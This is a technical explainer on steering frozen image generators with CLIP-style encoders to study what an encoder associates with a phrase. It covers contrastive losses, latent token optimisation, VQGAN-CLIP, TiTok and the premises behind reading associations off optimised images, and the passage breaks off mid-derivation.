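# Steering a frozen image generator with a CLIP-style encoder to see what a model associates with a phrase

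## The two networks and the question put to them

CLIP-guided image generation makes a picture from a phrase by combining two neural networks. The generator turns a set of numbers into an image but takes no text. The other network, a CLIP-style encoder, only computes how well an image matches a piece of text. A program starts from an arbitrary set of numbers and adjusts it step by step to raise the encoder's score for the resulting picture and the phrase. Artists began using the technique in early 2021, when OpenAI had announced its text-to-image model DALL-E but had not released it.

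Researchers also use this method to study the encoder itself. The finished picture contains details that the phrase doesn't mention, such as a background, a colour scheme, and perhaps people or objects. If those details come from the encoder, they are evidence of what it associates with the phrase. That inference depends on several assumptions, and understanding where they come in takes some knowledge of how each network works.

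### How an encoder learns to score

CLIP-style encoders are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and the texts people had put beside them on the public internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

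The team first trained a model to predict each caption word for word. This was slow, because people write very different things next to similar pictures. The team then switched to the easier task of predicting which text as a whole belongs to which image in a batch. This matching task was about four times more efficient than a simple baseline that predicted only which words a caption contained, as measured by how fast the model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

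A CLIP-style encoder consists of two networks. The image network $V$ takes in pixels, the text network $T$ takes in words, and each puts out a vector of the same length, typically several hundred numbers. This vector is the embedding of the image or the text. To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, one computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

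The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them, not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training reduces the angle between a photograph's embedding and its caption's, but image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the shared space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

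Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and write $v_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ for the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1 so that their dot product equals their cosine. CLIP's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\tau v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau v_j\cdot t_i}}\right)$$

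The left-hand fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities. It gives the probability that image $i$ goes with its own caption rather than with another text in the batch. The right-hand fraction gives the probability that the caption goes with image $i$ rather than with another image in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings.

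The scale factor $\tau$ is also learned, and it determines how much a small lead in cosine similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidate captions, and the right one leads by 0.1. CLIP's training began with $\tau$ at about 14, which gives the right caption a softmax probability of 81 per cent. Radford and colleagues capped $\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable, and at that value the same lead gives a probability of more than 99.99 per cent.

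Two years later Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition within the batch by a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. Their encoder, SigLIP, treats every combination of an image and a text as its own small classification problem: do these two belong together? *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), which takes SigLIP as its base model, gives the loss in this form (with $s_{ij}$ for the label):

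$$L_{\text{sigmoid}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(s_{ij}(\tau\,v_i\cdot t_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other combination. The learned bias $b$ compensates for the rarity of true pairs. Zhai and colleagues started $\tau$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, so a pair with a cosine of zero initially has a predicted probability of about 0.00005 of being a true pair. This is close to the share of true pairs in a batch of 32,768, which is about 0.00003.

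The softmax loss depends only on the differences between cosines in a batch, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. The sigmoid loss depends on their absolute values, and it gives a match a probability of one half exactly when the cosine equals $-b/\tau$. Both losses assume that a caption written for one image has nothing to do with any other image in the batch, which is false when, for example, the batch contains two photographs of dogs. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. In their tests, the sigmoid loss did clearly better than the softmax loss with batches below about 16,000, and the difference shrank as batches grew.

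*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes contrastive training of paired encoders as the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual representations. Newer models build on this method. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept the sigmoid loss and also trained the image network on other tasks, such as writing captions, locating the region that a caption describes, and filling in the features of hidden parts of an image. Their data came from a collection of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages.

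Developers often use the image half of such an encoder as the visual front end of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked combinations of encoders and language models, and SigLIP 2 encoders took the first six places. A version of OpenAI's original CLIP came twenty-fifth, with an average score of 49.8 against 55.0 for the winner. The associations an encoder has learned may therefore also affect the models built on it.

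### What the generator does

A generator works in the opposite direction, turning numbers into pixels. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell its output from real photographs. After training, almost any input vector produces an image that looks more or less like the training photographs, and different vectors produce different images.

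An image tokenizer can also provide a generator. The first half of this network compresses an image into a short sequence or grid of vectors, called latent tokens, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. The decoder can be used alone as a generator by feeding it chosen tokens. In many tokenizers, each token must come from a codebook, a finite list of permitted vectors. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) generate whole images from just 32 such tokens in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*.

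Here, "generator" means either kind of network, and "latent tokens" means whatever input it takes, including the single vector of a GAN. The decoder doesn't take text as input. To produce an image of a lawn mower, one has to find tokens that decode into one, and there are too many possible combinations to try one by one.

### Changing the input and keeping the weights

The gradient makes the search manageable. A neural network computes its output from two sets of numbers, the input and the weights. In ordinary training, the input is a given example, and an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The same algorithm can do this for each number in the input because, as *Feature Visualization* notes, neural networks are generally differentiable with respect to their inputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this fact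 to make images that a classifier scored highly for a chosen class. It used the same calculation as training, but changed the image and kept the trained weights fixed. A network whose weights do not change during a procedure is said to be frozen.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the update as

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $f$ is the score, $x$ the input and $\eta$ a small step size. A network with two weights shows the principle. Let the weights be 2 and −1 and the input $(1, 1)$, so that the score is $2\cdot 1-1\cdot 1=1$. The gradient with respect to the input is $(2,-1)$. A step of size 0.1 along it changes the input to $(1.2,\ 0.9)$, and the score rises to 1.5. The weights are still 2 and −1.

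For a real network, the gradient changes from point to point, so a program has to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. It will usually end at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score, but this may not be the highest point overall.

Token optimisation applies this to the generator and the encoder joined end to end. The text network embeds the target phrase $p$ once, and that embedding stays constant. The generator $G$ then decodes the current latent tokens $z$ into an image, the image network embeds the image, and the program computes the cosine between the two embeddings. Back-propagation carries the gradient of this cosine back through the image network to the pixels, and from the pixels back through the generator to the tokens. The program moves the tokens a small step in the direction that raises the cosine, decodes them again, and repeats the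 cycle, typically some hundreds of times. Both networks are frozen throughout. The result is the optimised image $G(z^*)$, where

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z}\ \cos\big(V(G(z)),\,T(p)\big)$$

Neither network learns anything during the procedure, because no weights change. The generator could already produce the optimised image, and the encoder would already have given it a high score.

### From DeepDream to Paint by Word

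The idea of reading a network's associations off such images is older than CLIP. It reached a wide public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a blog post by Google employees Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka about the technique that became known as DeepDream. They started from random noise and altered it towards what an image classifier would score as a banana. This did not work very well until they also required the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as neighbouring pixels resembling each other.

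Their best-known example concerned dumbbells. The optimised images contained dumbbells, but also a weightlifter's muscular arm. They concluded that the network had failed to isolate what makes a dumbbell, and guessed that it might never have been shown one without an arm holding it. This example already contains nearly everything people have since wanted from the method: an unrequested object in the picture, a conclusion about the network, and a conjecture about its training data.

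Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-made rules about natural images with a trained generator, a network that had learned to rebuild photographs from compressed features. They adjusted the generator's input code instead of the pixels, searching for the code whose image most strongly activated a chosen neuron in a classifier. The weights of both networks stayed fixed, and the search could reach only images the generator could draw. Using the generator made the pictures far more realistic.

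Nguyen and colleagues also explained why one should generate images instead of searching existing photographs for ones that activate the neuron. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates it, we can't tell from the photograph whether the grass contributed. But if an image made from scratch for the lawn-mower neuron contains grass, they argued, "we can be more confident" that the neuron has also learned to respond to grass.

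Earlier methods targeted neurons, such as the thousand outputs of an ImageNet classifier, each tied to one category. CLIP's text network can supply a target for any phrase. OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021, and people were using it to steer image generators within a day, according to *Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's history of the art scene that followed. A couple of weeks later, the artist Ryan Murdock published code for The Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to a GAN called BigGAN. A version with a codebook-based generator followed in April, and *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) later described it.

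In *Paint by Word*, Bau, Andonian and colleagues (2021) gave the method its general formula, with any image-text score in place of the cosine. They credit Murdock with the observation that CLIP can supply gradients to a generator. They described a division of labour in which the generator, which needs no text, is responsible for realism, so the similarity network only has to measure how well the image matches the text. They tried the method on 500 descriptions of birds, with a generator trained only on bird photographs. Crowd workers chose the resulting images over DALL-E's as the better match for the description in 65.4 per cent of comparisons. The narrow subject favoured the bird generator, as Bau and colleagues point out, and the search in that test began with a method that does not use gradients.

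The technique is still used for design as well as art. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) explains its simplest form, which uses no generator. The text stays constant while the gradient from the frozen image encoder updates a blank canvas.

### The six premises

In its history, ML Berkeley writes of outputs from The Big Sleep that "we are literally seeing how CLIP interprets words". It also mentions a more restrained interpretation, that the images are something like a statistical average of the internet when OpenAI gathered the training data. Under both interpretations, the images provide information about the encoder, so both depend on much the same chain of steps.

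Suppose the target phrase is "a lawn mower" and the optimised image shows a mower standing on grass. Someone may conclude that the encoder associates lawn mowers with grass, meaning that it scores grass as fitting the phrase even though the phrase does not mention it. This conclusion depends on premises 1 to 4 below. Extending it to a vision-language model that contains the encoder also requires premise 5. The claim that the association is active when the encoder processes an ordinary photograph depends on premise 6.

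1. The content comes from the encoder and not from the generator or the starting tokens. A generator trained mostly on outdoor photographs might put a lawn under any machine, and a run that started from a picture of a meadow might just have kept the green.

2. A high score marks a match in meaning. The procedure looks for a large cosine and for nothing else. An adversarial image has one too, through patterns that neither people nor other networks recognise as a lawn mower.

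3. What the image adds to the phrase is an association and not an accident of one run. Different starting tokens can lead to different local maxima, and the next picture might show the mower in a garage.

4. The association belongs to this encoder and not to the procedure. If the same settings produced grass with every encoder that anyone plugged in, the picture would say little about the one under study.

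5. The association carries over to larger models built on the encoder. A vision-language model usually takes over only the image network, joins it to a language model and trains the combination further, whereas the target embedding in token optimisation came from the text network.

6. The encoder uses the association on ordinary images. For grass to belong to an internal concept of a lawn mower, in the sense of something the network represents and uses on ordinary inputs, it has to make a difference when the input is a photograph that somebody took, and not only when an optimiser has spent hundreds of steps raising the score.

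## How the latent tokens are optimised

Several of these premises depend on procedural details such as where the tokens start, how the program crops the picture before scoring it, and when it stops. Lao Beyer and colleagues print a basic version of the optimisation loop in seven lines, and most refinements in use add to it.

### One iteration

A full iteration adds two operations to the cycle of decoding, scoring and adjusting. If the generator has a codebook, the program first replaces each token with the nearest codebook vector. After decoding, it takes several random crops of the image and scales them to the encoder's input size. It may also flip, tilt or recolour them. The score is the average cosine over the crops, and an optimiser uses the gradient of this score to adjust the tokens. The seven-line version skips the cropping and scores the whole image.

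Write $A_k$ for the operation that produces crop $k$, $v_k=V(A_k(G(z)))$ for the embedding of that crop, and $t$ for the embedding of the phrase, scaled to length 1. With $K$ crops, the score is

$$S(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k,\qquad c_k=\cos(v_k,t)$$

The gradient of the cosine with respect to the embedding of crop $k$ is

$$g_k=\frac{1}{\lVert v_k\rVert}\left(t-c_k\,\frac{v_k}{\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

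The bracket contains the part of the phrase's embedding that is perpendicular to the image's embedding. Suppose the image's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and the phrase's is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, so their cosine is 0.6. The gradient is then $(0.6,\ 0.8)-0.6\cdot(1,\ 0)=(0,\ 0.8)$. Adding 0.1 times this gradient would move the image's embedding to $(1,\ 0.08)$ and raise the cosine to about 0.66.

The program cannot move the embedding directly, because the only numbers it may change are the tokens. The chain rule translates the gradient back through each stage:

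$$\nabla_z S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_G^{\top}\,J_{A_k}^{\top}\,J_V^{\top}\,g_k$$

Each $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a stage changes when each input changes slightly. Read from right to left, the formula converts a change in the embedding into a change in the pixels of the crop, then into a change in the pixels of the whole image, and finally into a change in the tokens. The last stage removes any part of the pixel gradient that no small change in the tokens can reproduce. This is how the generator restricts the search. For example, if the encoder's gradient favours a faint pattern of dots that the generator cannot draw, the tokens do not move towards it.

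Both procedures described below use Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for every number in the tokens. To update a number, Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by a fixed learning rate. A number whose gradient stays constant therefore changes by about the learning rate at each iteration, whether the gradient is large or small. For the same reason, multiplying the whole loss by ten would have almost no effect on the updates.

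### Snapping to the codebook

A codebook complicates the calculation of the gradient. For a token $z$ and a codebook $C$, vector quantisation picks the nearest entry:

$$q(z)=\arg\min_{c\in C}\lVert z-c\rVert$$

Moving a token slightly usually leaves its nearest entry unchanged, so the image and its score don't change either. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the boundaries between entries, where the image does change. Plain back-propagation would therefore leave the tokens at their starting values.

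The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. When the program computes the image, it uses the codebook entry. When it computes the gradient, it treats the lookup as if it had returned the token unchanged, so that the gradient for the entry becomes the gradient for the token. In code, this takes one line:

$$\tilde q(z)=z+\mathrm{sg}\big(q(z)-z\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") returns its argument but is treated as a constant in back-propagation. As a result, $\tilde q(z)$ has the value $q(z)$ but a derivative of 1 with respect to $z$. Developers of codebook tokenizers already need this device to train the encoder and the codebook together.

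A simple example of the search uses a codebook of three numbers: 0, 1 and 2. The "image" is the chosen number $q$ itself, and the score is $-\tfrac12(q-2)^2$, which is highest at $q=2$. The gradient with respect to $q$ is $2-q$. The token starts at 0.4, which snaps to 0, and the program takes plain gradient steps of size 0.03.

| Steps taken | Token | Snaps to | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
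| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 34 | 1.48 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 35 | 1.51 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first step changes the token but not the image. The second moves the token past 0.5, and the image jumps from 0 to 1. The image then stays at 1 for 32 steps and jumps again at the 35th. After that, the gradient is zero and the token stays at 1.51.

The example works because the program stores the continuous token rather than the codebook entry it snaps to. If the program overwrote the token with that entry after each step, the token would move from 0 to 0.06, snap back to 0, and never reach another entry. Lao Beyer and colleagues found that decoding the continuous token directly, without the codebook, gives poor results with a decoder trained on codebook entries.

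The estimator can also keep the token from settling. If the best value in the example is 0.6 instead of 2, the gradient is 0.6 at $q=0$, which pushes the token up, and −0.4 at $q=1$, which pushes it down. The token hovers around 0.5, and the image keeps switching between 0 and 1. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps returns whichever image it has reached, even if that is 0, which scores lower than 1. In a real run, each token is a vector of several numbers that all move at once, and the picture may change whenever any one of them crosses a boundary. Some details of an optimised image may therefore depend on the exact iteration at which the run ended, which is one reason to compare several runs before calling a detail an association.

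### Cosine or squared angle

Programs that minimise a loss can use the negative cosine. Crowson and colleagues use the squared spherical distance instead, that is, the square of the angle between the two embeddings. Let $\theta$ be this angle in radians. With a factor of one half, which makes the two losses change at the same rate when the angle is small, they are

$$L_{\cos}=-\cos\theta,\qquad L_{\text{angle}}=\tfrac12\,\theta^2$$

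Both losses are lowest when the angle is zero. Their derivatives with respect to the angle are $\sin\theta$ and $\theta$, so for a single image their gradients point in the same direction but differ in magnitude.

| Cosine | Angle $\theta$ | Gradient of $-\cos\theta$ | Gradient of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.451 |
| 0.6 | 0.927 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| 0.1 | 1.471 | 0.995 | 1.471 |
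| −0.5 | 2.094 | 0.866 | 2.094 |
| −0.9 | 2.691 | 0.436 | 2.691 |

At a cosine of 0.6, the gradient of the squared angle is only 16 per cent larger than that of the cosine loss, but the gap widens as image and text move apart. The squared angle's gradient keeps growing, while the cosine loss's gradient peaks at a right angle and then shrinks, so it is as small at a cosine of −0.9 as at 0.9.

Real runs cover only part of this range. When Lao Beyer and colleagues paired prompts with random photographs, the average CLIP cosine was 0.12 before optimisation and 0.36 after it. Between those values, the gradient of the cosine loss falls by 6 per cent and that of the squared angle by 17 per cent. Adam's rescaling removes most of this difference.

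The choice between the cosine loss and the squared angle matters more when the program averages over crops. If one crop has a cosine of 0.1 and another has 0.4, the cosine loss gives the poorer match 9 per cent more weight, while the squared angle gives it 27 per cent more. The squared angle therefore puts more weight on the parts of the picture that do not yet fit the phrase. It also changes how much the match with the phrase counts relative to any penalty that the program adds to the loss.

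### VQGAN-CLIP

Most people first used token optimisation through VQGAN-CLIP. Crowson and colleagues report that commercial websites used it to make more than 10 million images within about a year of its release. Its generator, VQGAN, is a tokenizer with a codebook and a two-dimensional grid of tokens, each of which mainly describes one region of the picture. The generator and encoder together have 227 million weights.

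A run starts from an image of random pixels or a picture the user wants to edit. Crowson and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.15 for 400 iterations. A run took about 188 seconds on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre processor of the time, and more than 15 minutes on the older K80. Crowson and colleagues kept memory use below 11 gigabytes so that anyone with a free account on Google's notebook service could run the program.

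They found that the gradient from a single view of the image was very noisy. They therefore took many random crops, altered each one differently, and averaged the loss over all of them. Their alterations were

- horizontal flips
- affine projections, which shift, rotate, scale or skew the picture
- perspective projections, as if the camera were looking at the picture from an angle
- colour jitter, meaning small random changes of colour and brightness
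- random noise added to the pixels.

These changes preserve most of what an image depicts but remove much of the noise in the gradient. When the team tried them separately, affine projections reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates of the subject, perspective projections made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and adding noise separated the foreground better from the background. The evidence for these effects is a set of example pictures for three prompts, so it is suggestive at best.

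Averaging over crops also favours images whose parts fit the phrase separately. A crop that misses the lawn mower can still score well if it contains something else that fits, such as grass. Crowson and colleagues considered the risk that a crop might cut out an important object and found that it caused no problems in practice, but their aim was to make attractive pictures. Someone testing whether an encoder associates mowers with grass could be misled, because small crops may produce more grass than the encoder's score for the whole picture would justify.

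Even with these alterations, the pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture. The team therefore added a penalty on large token values:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of values in the tokens and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The program lowers $\alpha$ by 0.005 over the run. The L2 penalty grows with the square of each value, so it pulls tokens towards zero unless they improve the match enough to offset it. The pictures became more coherent with it. An earlier version optimised probabilities over the codebook entries at each grid position, but it was slower and tended to settle on particular entries early in the run, before a penalty could have any effect.

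Crowson and colleagues compared VQGAN-CLIP's pictures with those of trained text-to-image models by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each image matched its prompt. They told raters to score a good-looking picture that missed the prompt below a worse-looking one that matched it. Over twelve prompts, VQGAN-CLIP had a mean rating of 4.6. minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, had 2.7, and two versions of OpenAI's GLIDE had 2.3 and 3.3. The higher-rated version of GLIDE also used CLIP for guidance. VQGAN-CLIP scored highest on eleven of the twelve prompts.

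The design favoured the other models in one respect, because the team showed the best of five images from each of them but the first and only image from VQGAN-CLIP. It was weak in other respects. The team chose the prompts themselves from experience with these models, although they did not know how the models would do on these prompts. OpenAI had refused them access to the full versions of DALL-E and GLIDE, so they used smaller public ones. They do not give the number of raters, but all 48 published mean scores are consistent with multiples of one sixth, which suggests six ratings per image. The ratings are reasonable evidence that token optimisation can produce pictures people recognise as matching a phrase, but they do not show whether the unrequested details came from CLIP.

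### Thirty-two tokens

Lao Beyer and colleagues replaced the grid with a much shorter code. Their generator is the decoder of TiTok, a tokenizer that represents an image as a one-dimensional sequence of 32 tokens. TiTok's encoder splits the image into patches. Several layers of attention, a mechanism that passes information between tokens, then let the 32 tokens gather information from all the patches. A token therefore has no fixed place in the image and can affect, for example, the lighting everywhere. TiTok's decoder predicts the two-dimensional grid of an older tokenizer, whose decoder then produces the pixels.

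TiTok's codebook has 4,096 ($2^{12}$) entries, so each token carries 12 bits and a whole image carries $32\times12=384$ bits. Lao Beyer and colleagues could try all 4,096 entries for a single token and keep the one that changed the picture most. They needed the gradient to optimise all 32 tokens together, because there are about $4\times10^{115}$ possible sequences.

Their basic algorithm is the loop described above without the crops. It starts from the continuous vectors that TiTok's encoder produces from a picture and optimises them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1.

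Four optional changes improve on this. The first is to average the score over 8 random crops, each covering 75 per cent of the image. This is far milder than VQGAN-CLIP's treatment, and any reasonably sized subject will appear at least partly in every crop. The second is to return a running average of the tokens instead of their final values, with a decay factor of 0.98, so that the result reflects roughly the last 50 iterations. This should reduce the effect of stopping while a token is hovering at a boundary.

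The third change adds random noise to the tokens at the start of each iteration, with a variance that starts at 0.3 and falls to zero by iteration 200. The program adds the noise to the stored tokens, so the noise accumulates across iterations and the early part of the run is partly a random walk. The fourth change is an L2 penalty with a weight of 0.02. The published algorithm adds the penalty term to the score before a step of gradient ascent, which would reward large tokens. Since the text describes the term as regularisation, the plus sign is presumably a mistake, and a reimplementation should subtract the term instead.

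Lao Beyer and colleagues tested the effect of these changes on 5,000 images made from prompts such as "a photo of a leopard", using two standard measures of image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many categories. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

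| Version, 300 iterations | FID | Inception Score | CLIP cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 14.8 | 140 | 0.39 |
| With random crops | 15.3 | 157 | 0.40 |
| With averaged tokens | 15.1 | 160 | 0.39 |
| With token noise | 14.5 | 165 | 0.39 |
| With L2 penalty | 14.6 | 182 | 0.38 |

The changes raised the Inception Score by 30 per cent but barely changed the cosine. Images that the guiding encoder scores about equally can therefore differ considerably in how well another network recognises them, and which of them the program produces depends on its settings. With crops and averaging, running the algorithm for 400 iterations instead of 200 raised both the cosine, from 0.38 to 0.40, and the Inception Score, from 149 to 169, with hardly any change in FID.

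A run of 300 iterations with 8 crops takes 7 seconds on an NVIDIA A100. At that rate, one A100 can make about 500 images in an hour, enough to run the same phrase many times from different starting points.

### Where the tokens start

The basic algorithm starts from a photograph, which Lao Beyer and colleagues call the seed image. For most of their tests, they drew 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet and, for each prompt, picked the seed from the ten with the highest CLIP scores. CLIP therefore influences both the choice of seed and the optimisation that follows.

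The optimised image can keep traces of its seed. When Lao Beyer and colleagues started from a photograph of a blue jay and steered it towards "in a forest" or "perched on a fence", the bird kept its pose. This is useful for editing, but in a study of associations it means that a detail may come from the photograph. The image moves further from its seed as the run continues, and the researchers recommend choosing the number of iterations case by case. They suggest that a program could stop the run when the score levels off, but have not built this.

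The optimisation can also start from random tokens. The program draws every number in the 32 continuous vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the best of the values the team tried. Drawing the numbers this way worked better than picking random entries from the codebook. After 300 iterations, the images had a FID of 17.0 and an Inception Score of 114, compared with 15.1 and 160 when starting from a seed chosen by CLIP. With token noise, the L2 penalty and 100 more iterations, the random start reached a FID of 15.5 and an Inception Score of 152.

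Starting from random tokens produced better images than starting from a photograph unrelated to the prompt, which gave a FID of 20.7 and an Inception Score of only 75. A plausible explanation is that the photograph already contains a coherent scene, which the gradient has to remove before it can build another. Random tokens are therefore the better start for reading associations, since they also add no content from a photograph.

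Optimisation can produce different images even when the phrase, the networks and the starting tokens are the same. Lao Beyer and colleagues noticed that some of the graphics processor's routines give very slightly different results each time they run, and that these differences alone were enough to produce diverse images. The codebook probably contributes to this, because a tiny difference can determine which side of a boundary a token falls on, and the two runs then follow different gradients. A single optimised image is therefore one sample from a range of possible results.

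### Newer tokenizers and noise as input

In 2026 researchers extended the method in several directions. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, kept TiTok's 32-token decoder but optimised only one token. Their method, RegToken, first runs a source picture through an image encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from images without text. In encoders of this kind, a few tokens take on unusually large values and seem to hold information about the scene as a whole, such as its layout and lighting. RegToken extracts this information, converts it into a codebook entry $\tilde r$, and mixes it into one position $z_0$ of the token sequence. The program then solves

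$$\min_{z_0}\ L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\lVert z_0-\tilde r\rVert^2$$

while the other tokens stay as they are. The second term keeps the optimised token close to the one extracted from the picture.

With this addition, the CLIP score rose from 0.40 to 0.45 and FID improved from 21.2 to 20.1. Most of the gain depended on the source picture. When Hong and colleagues took the information from another image of the same class, the CLIP score was 0.41, and with an unrelated image it was 0.40, the same as without the addition. They also report that the optimisation needed 52 steps instead of 74 to reach a set score, but they give the total budget as 50 steps, so it is unclear how large the speed-up was. Like a seed image, the method brings in content from a picture that somebody chose, which is a disadvantage for a study of associations.

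Some newer tokenizers allow search without gradients. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses FlexTok, a tokenizer trained so that the first few tokens of a sequence decode into a complete picture. The first token fixes the general kind of scene and later ones add detail. When Gao and colleagues decoded the same first token nine times with different random seeds, they got nine pictures of a similar kind, such as plants, bags or furniture.

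This order allows a beam search. The program tries candidates for the first token, decodes each into an image, scores the images against the phrase with CLIP or a similar scorer, and keeps the best few. It then tries continuations of each and repeats the process. By keeping five sequences at each step, Gao and colleagues obtained coherent images that matched the prompt, without training a model to predict tokens. The same search failed with two-dimensional grids and with one-dimensional tokenizers like TiTok, whose tokens have no such order, because the early tokens give too little information about the finished picture.

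Beam search needs no straight-through estimator, because every candidate is already a codebook entry. It also works with encoders that return a score but don't expose their gradients. However, the first token it chooses has the largest effect on the final image. If the best-scoring first token decodes into a garden, every later image will be a more detailed garden, and we won't know whether the encoder would have scored a finished garage higher.

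The optimisation loop accepts any score that has a gradient. Lao Beyer and colleagues used it to fill in missing parts of photographs by rewarding images that agree with the visible part. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) uses token optimisation to test the tokenizer instead of the encoder. The test starts from a random token, optimises towards a given picture instead of a phrase, and measures how the progress is distributed over the run.

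Other researchers optimise the input of diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image, traditionally over many steps of noise removal. Passing a gradient back through all the steps takes a lot of compute, but recent versions need only one step. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) optimised the noise for several such models, mainly FLUX-schnell. FLUX-schnell's input is 65,536 continuous numbers, compared with TiTok's 384 bits, so an optimiser has far more ways to raise the score without improving the picture.

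The danger is that the input stops looking like noise. The generator learned to work with white noise, in which every number is independent of its neighbours, and it produces artefacts when the optimiser imposes a pattern. Earlier methods added a penalty for departures from noise, much as VQGAN-CLIP penalises large tokens. Hwang and Sung correct the gradient itself. They break it down into frequencies, group these into blocks of $B=16$, and adjust each block so that its values $y_j$ have the same overall size as in white noise:

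$$\sum_{j}|y_j|=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}B\approx14.2,\qquad \sum_{j}|y_j|^2=B=16$$

No single frequency can then dominate, and the step resembles noise. Their program applies the same correction to the input after each step. The correction has a closed formula and takes 0.04 per cent of the running time.

The main test maximised a score that predicts how attractive people would find the image. The score rose from 6.0 to 8.9 in 200 iterations, which took 232 seconds, while earlier methods reached about 7.1 in the same number of iterations. A second scorer, not used in the optimisation, rated the images as highly as before.

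Hwang and Sung used scorers trained on human preferences, but the cosine similarity from a CLIP-style encoder could replace them. The images would probably look better than TiTok's, but they would be harder to interpret because FLUX-schnell is a text-to-image model and also receives the prompt. If the prompt were "a lawn mower", FLUX-schnell would draw a lawn because of its own training, even before the encoder scored any images.

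## What the generator contributes to the image

Unlike FLUX-schnell, TiTok's decoder receives no text, but it learned from photographs. If most of the lawn mowers in those photographs stood on grass, the tokens that decode into a mower may tend to produce grass as well, regardless of how the encoder scores it. *Feature Visualization* noted in 2017 that learned generators give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the generator and which from the network under study.

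### Range, prior and preference

A generator's range is the set of all images it can produce. TiTok's 32 tokens allow at most $2^{384}$ images, and it cannot produce any others, however highly the encoder scores them. The generator's prior is how often it produces each kind of image when its input is random. A rare image is still in the range, but a search is less likely to find it. The encoder's preference is its ranking of all possible images, including those outside the range, by their cosine similarity with the phrase.

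If a generator cannot draw an object, it may leave the object out with no visible sign of the omission. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 images from each of several GANs with 10,000 real photographs, using a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew fewer people, cars and fences than the photographs contained. The team then searched for the settings of the GAN's later layers that best reproduced a given photograph. This search reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly, but when a photograph showed a large human figure, the reconstruction showed the scene without the person, rather than with a blurred or distorted one.

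Suppose that optimised images for "a church" never contain people. The images would look the same whether the encoder does not associate churches with people or the generator cannot draw people.

A simple model shows how the prior and the preference combine. Suppose a procedure produces image $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_G(x)\,e^{\beta\cos(V(x),\,T(p))}$$

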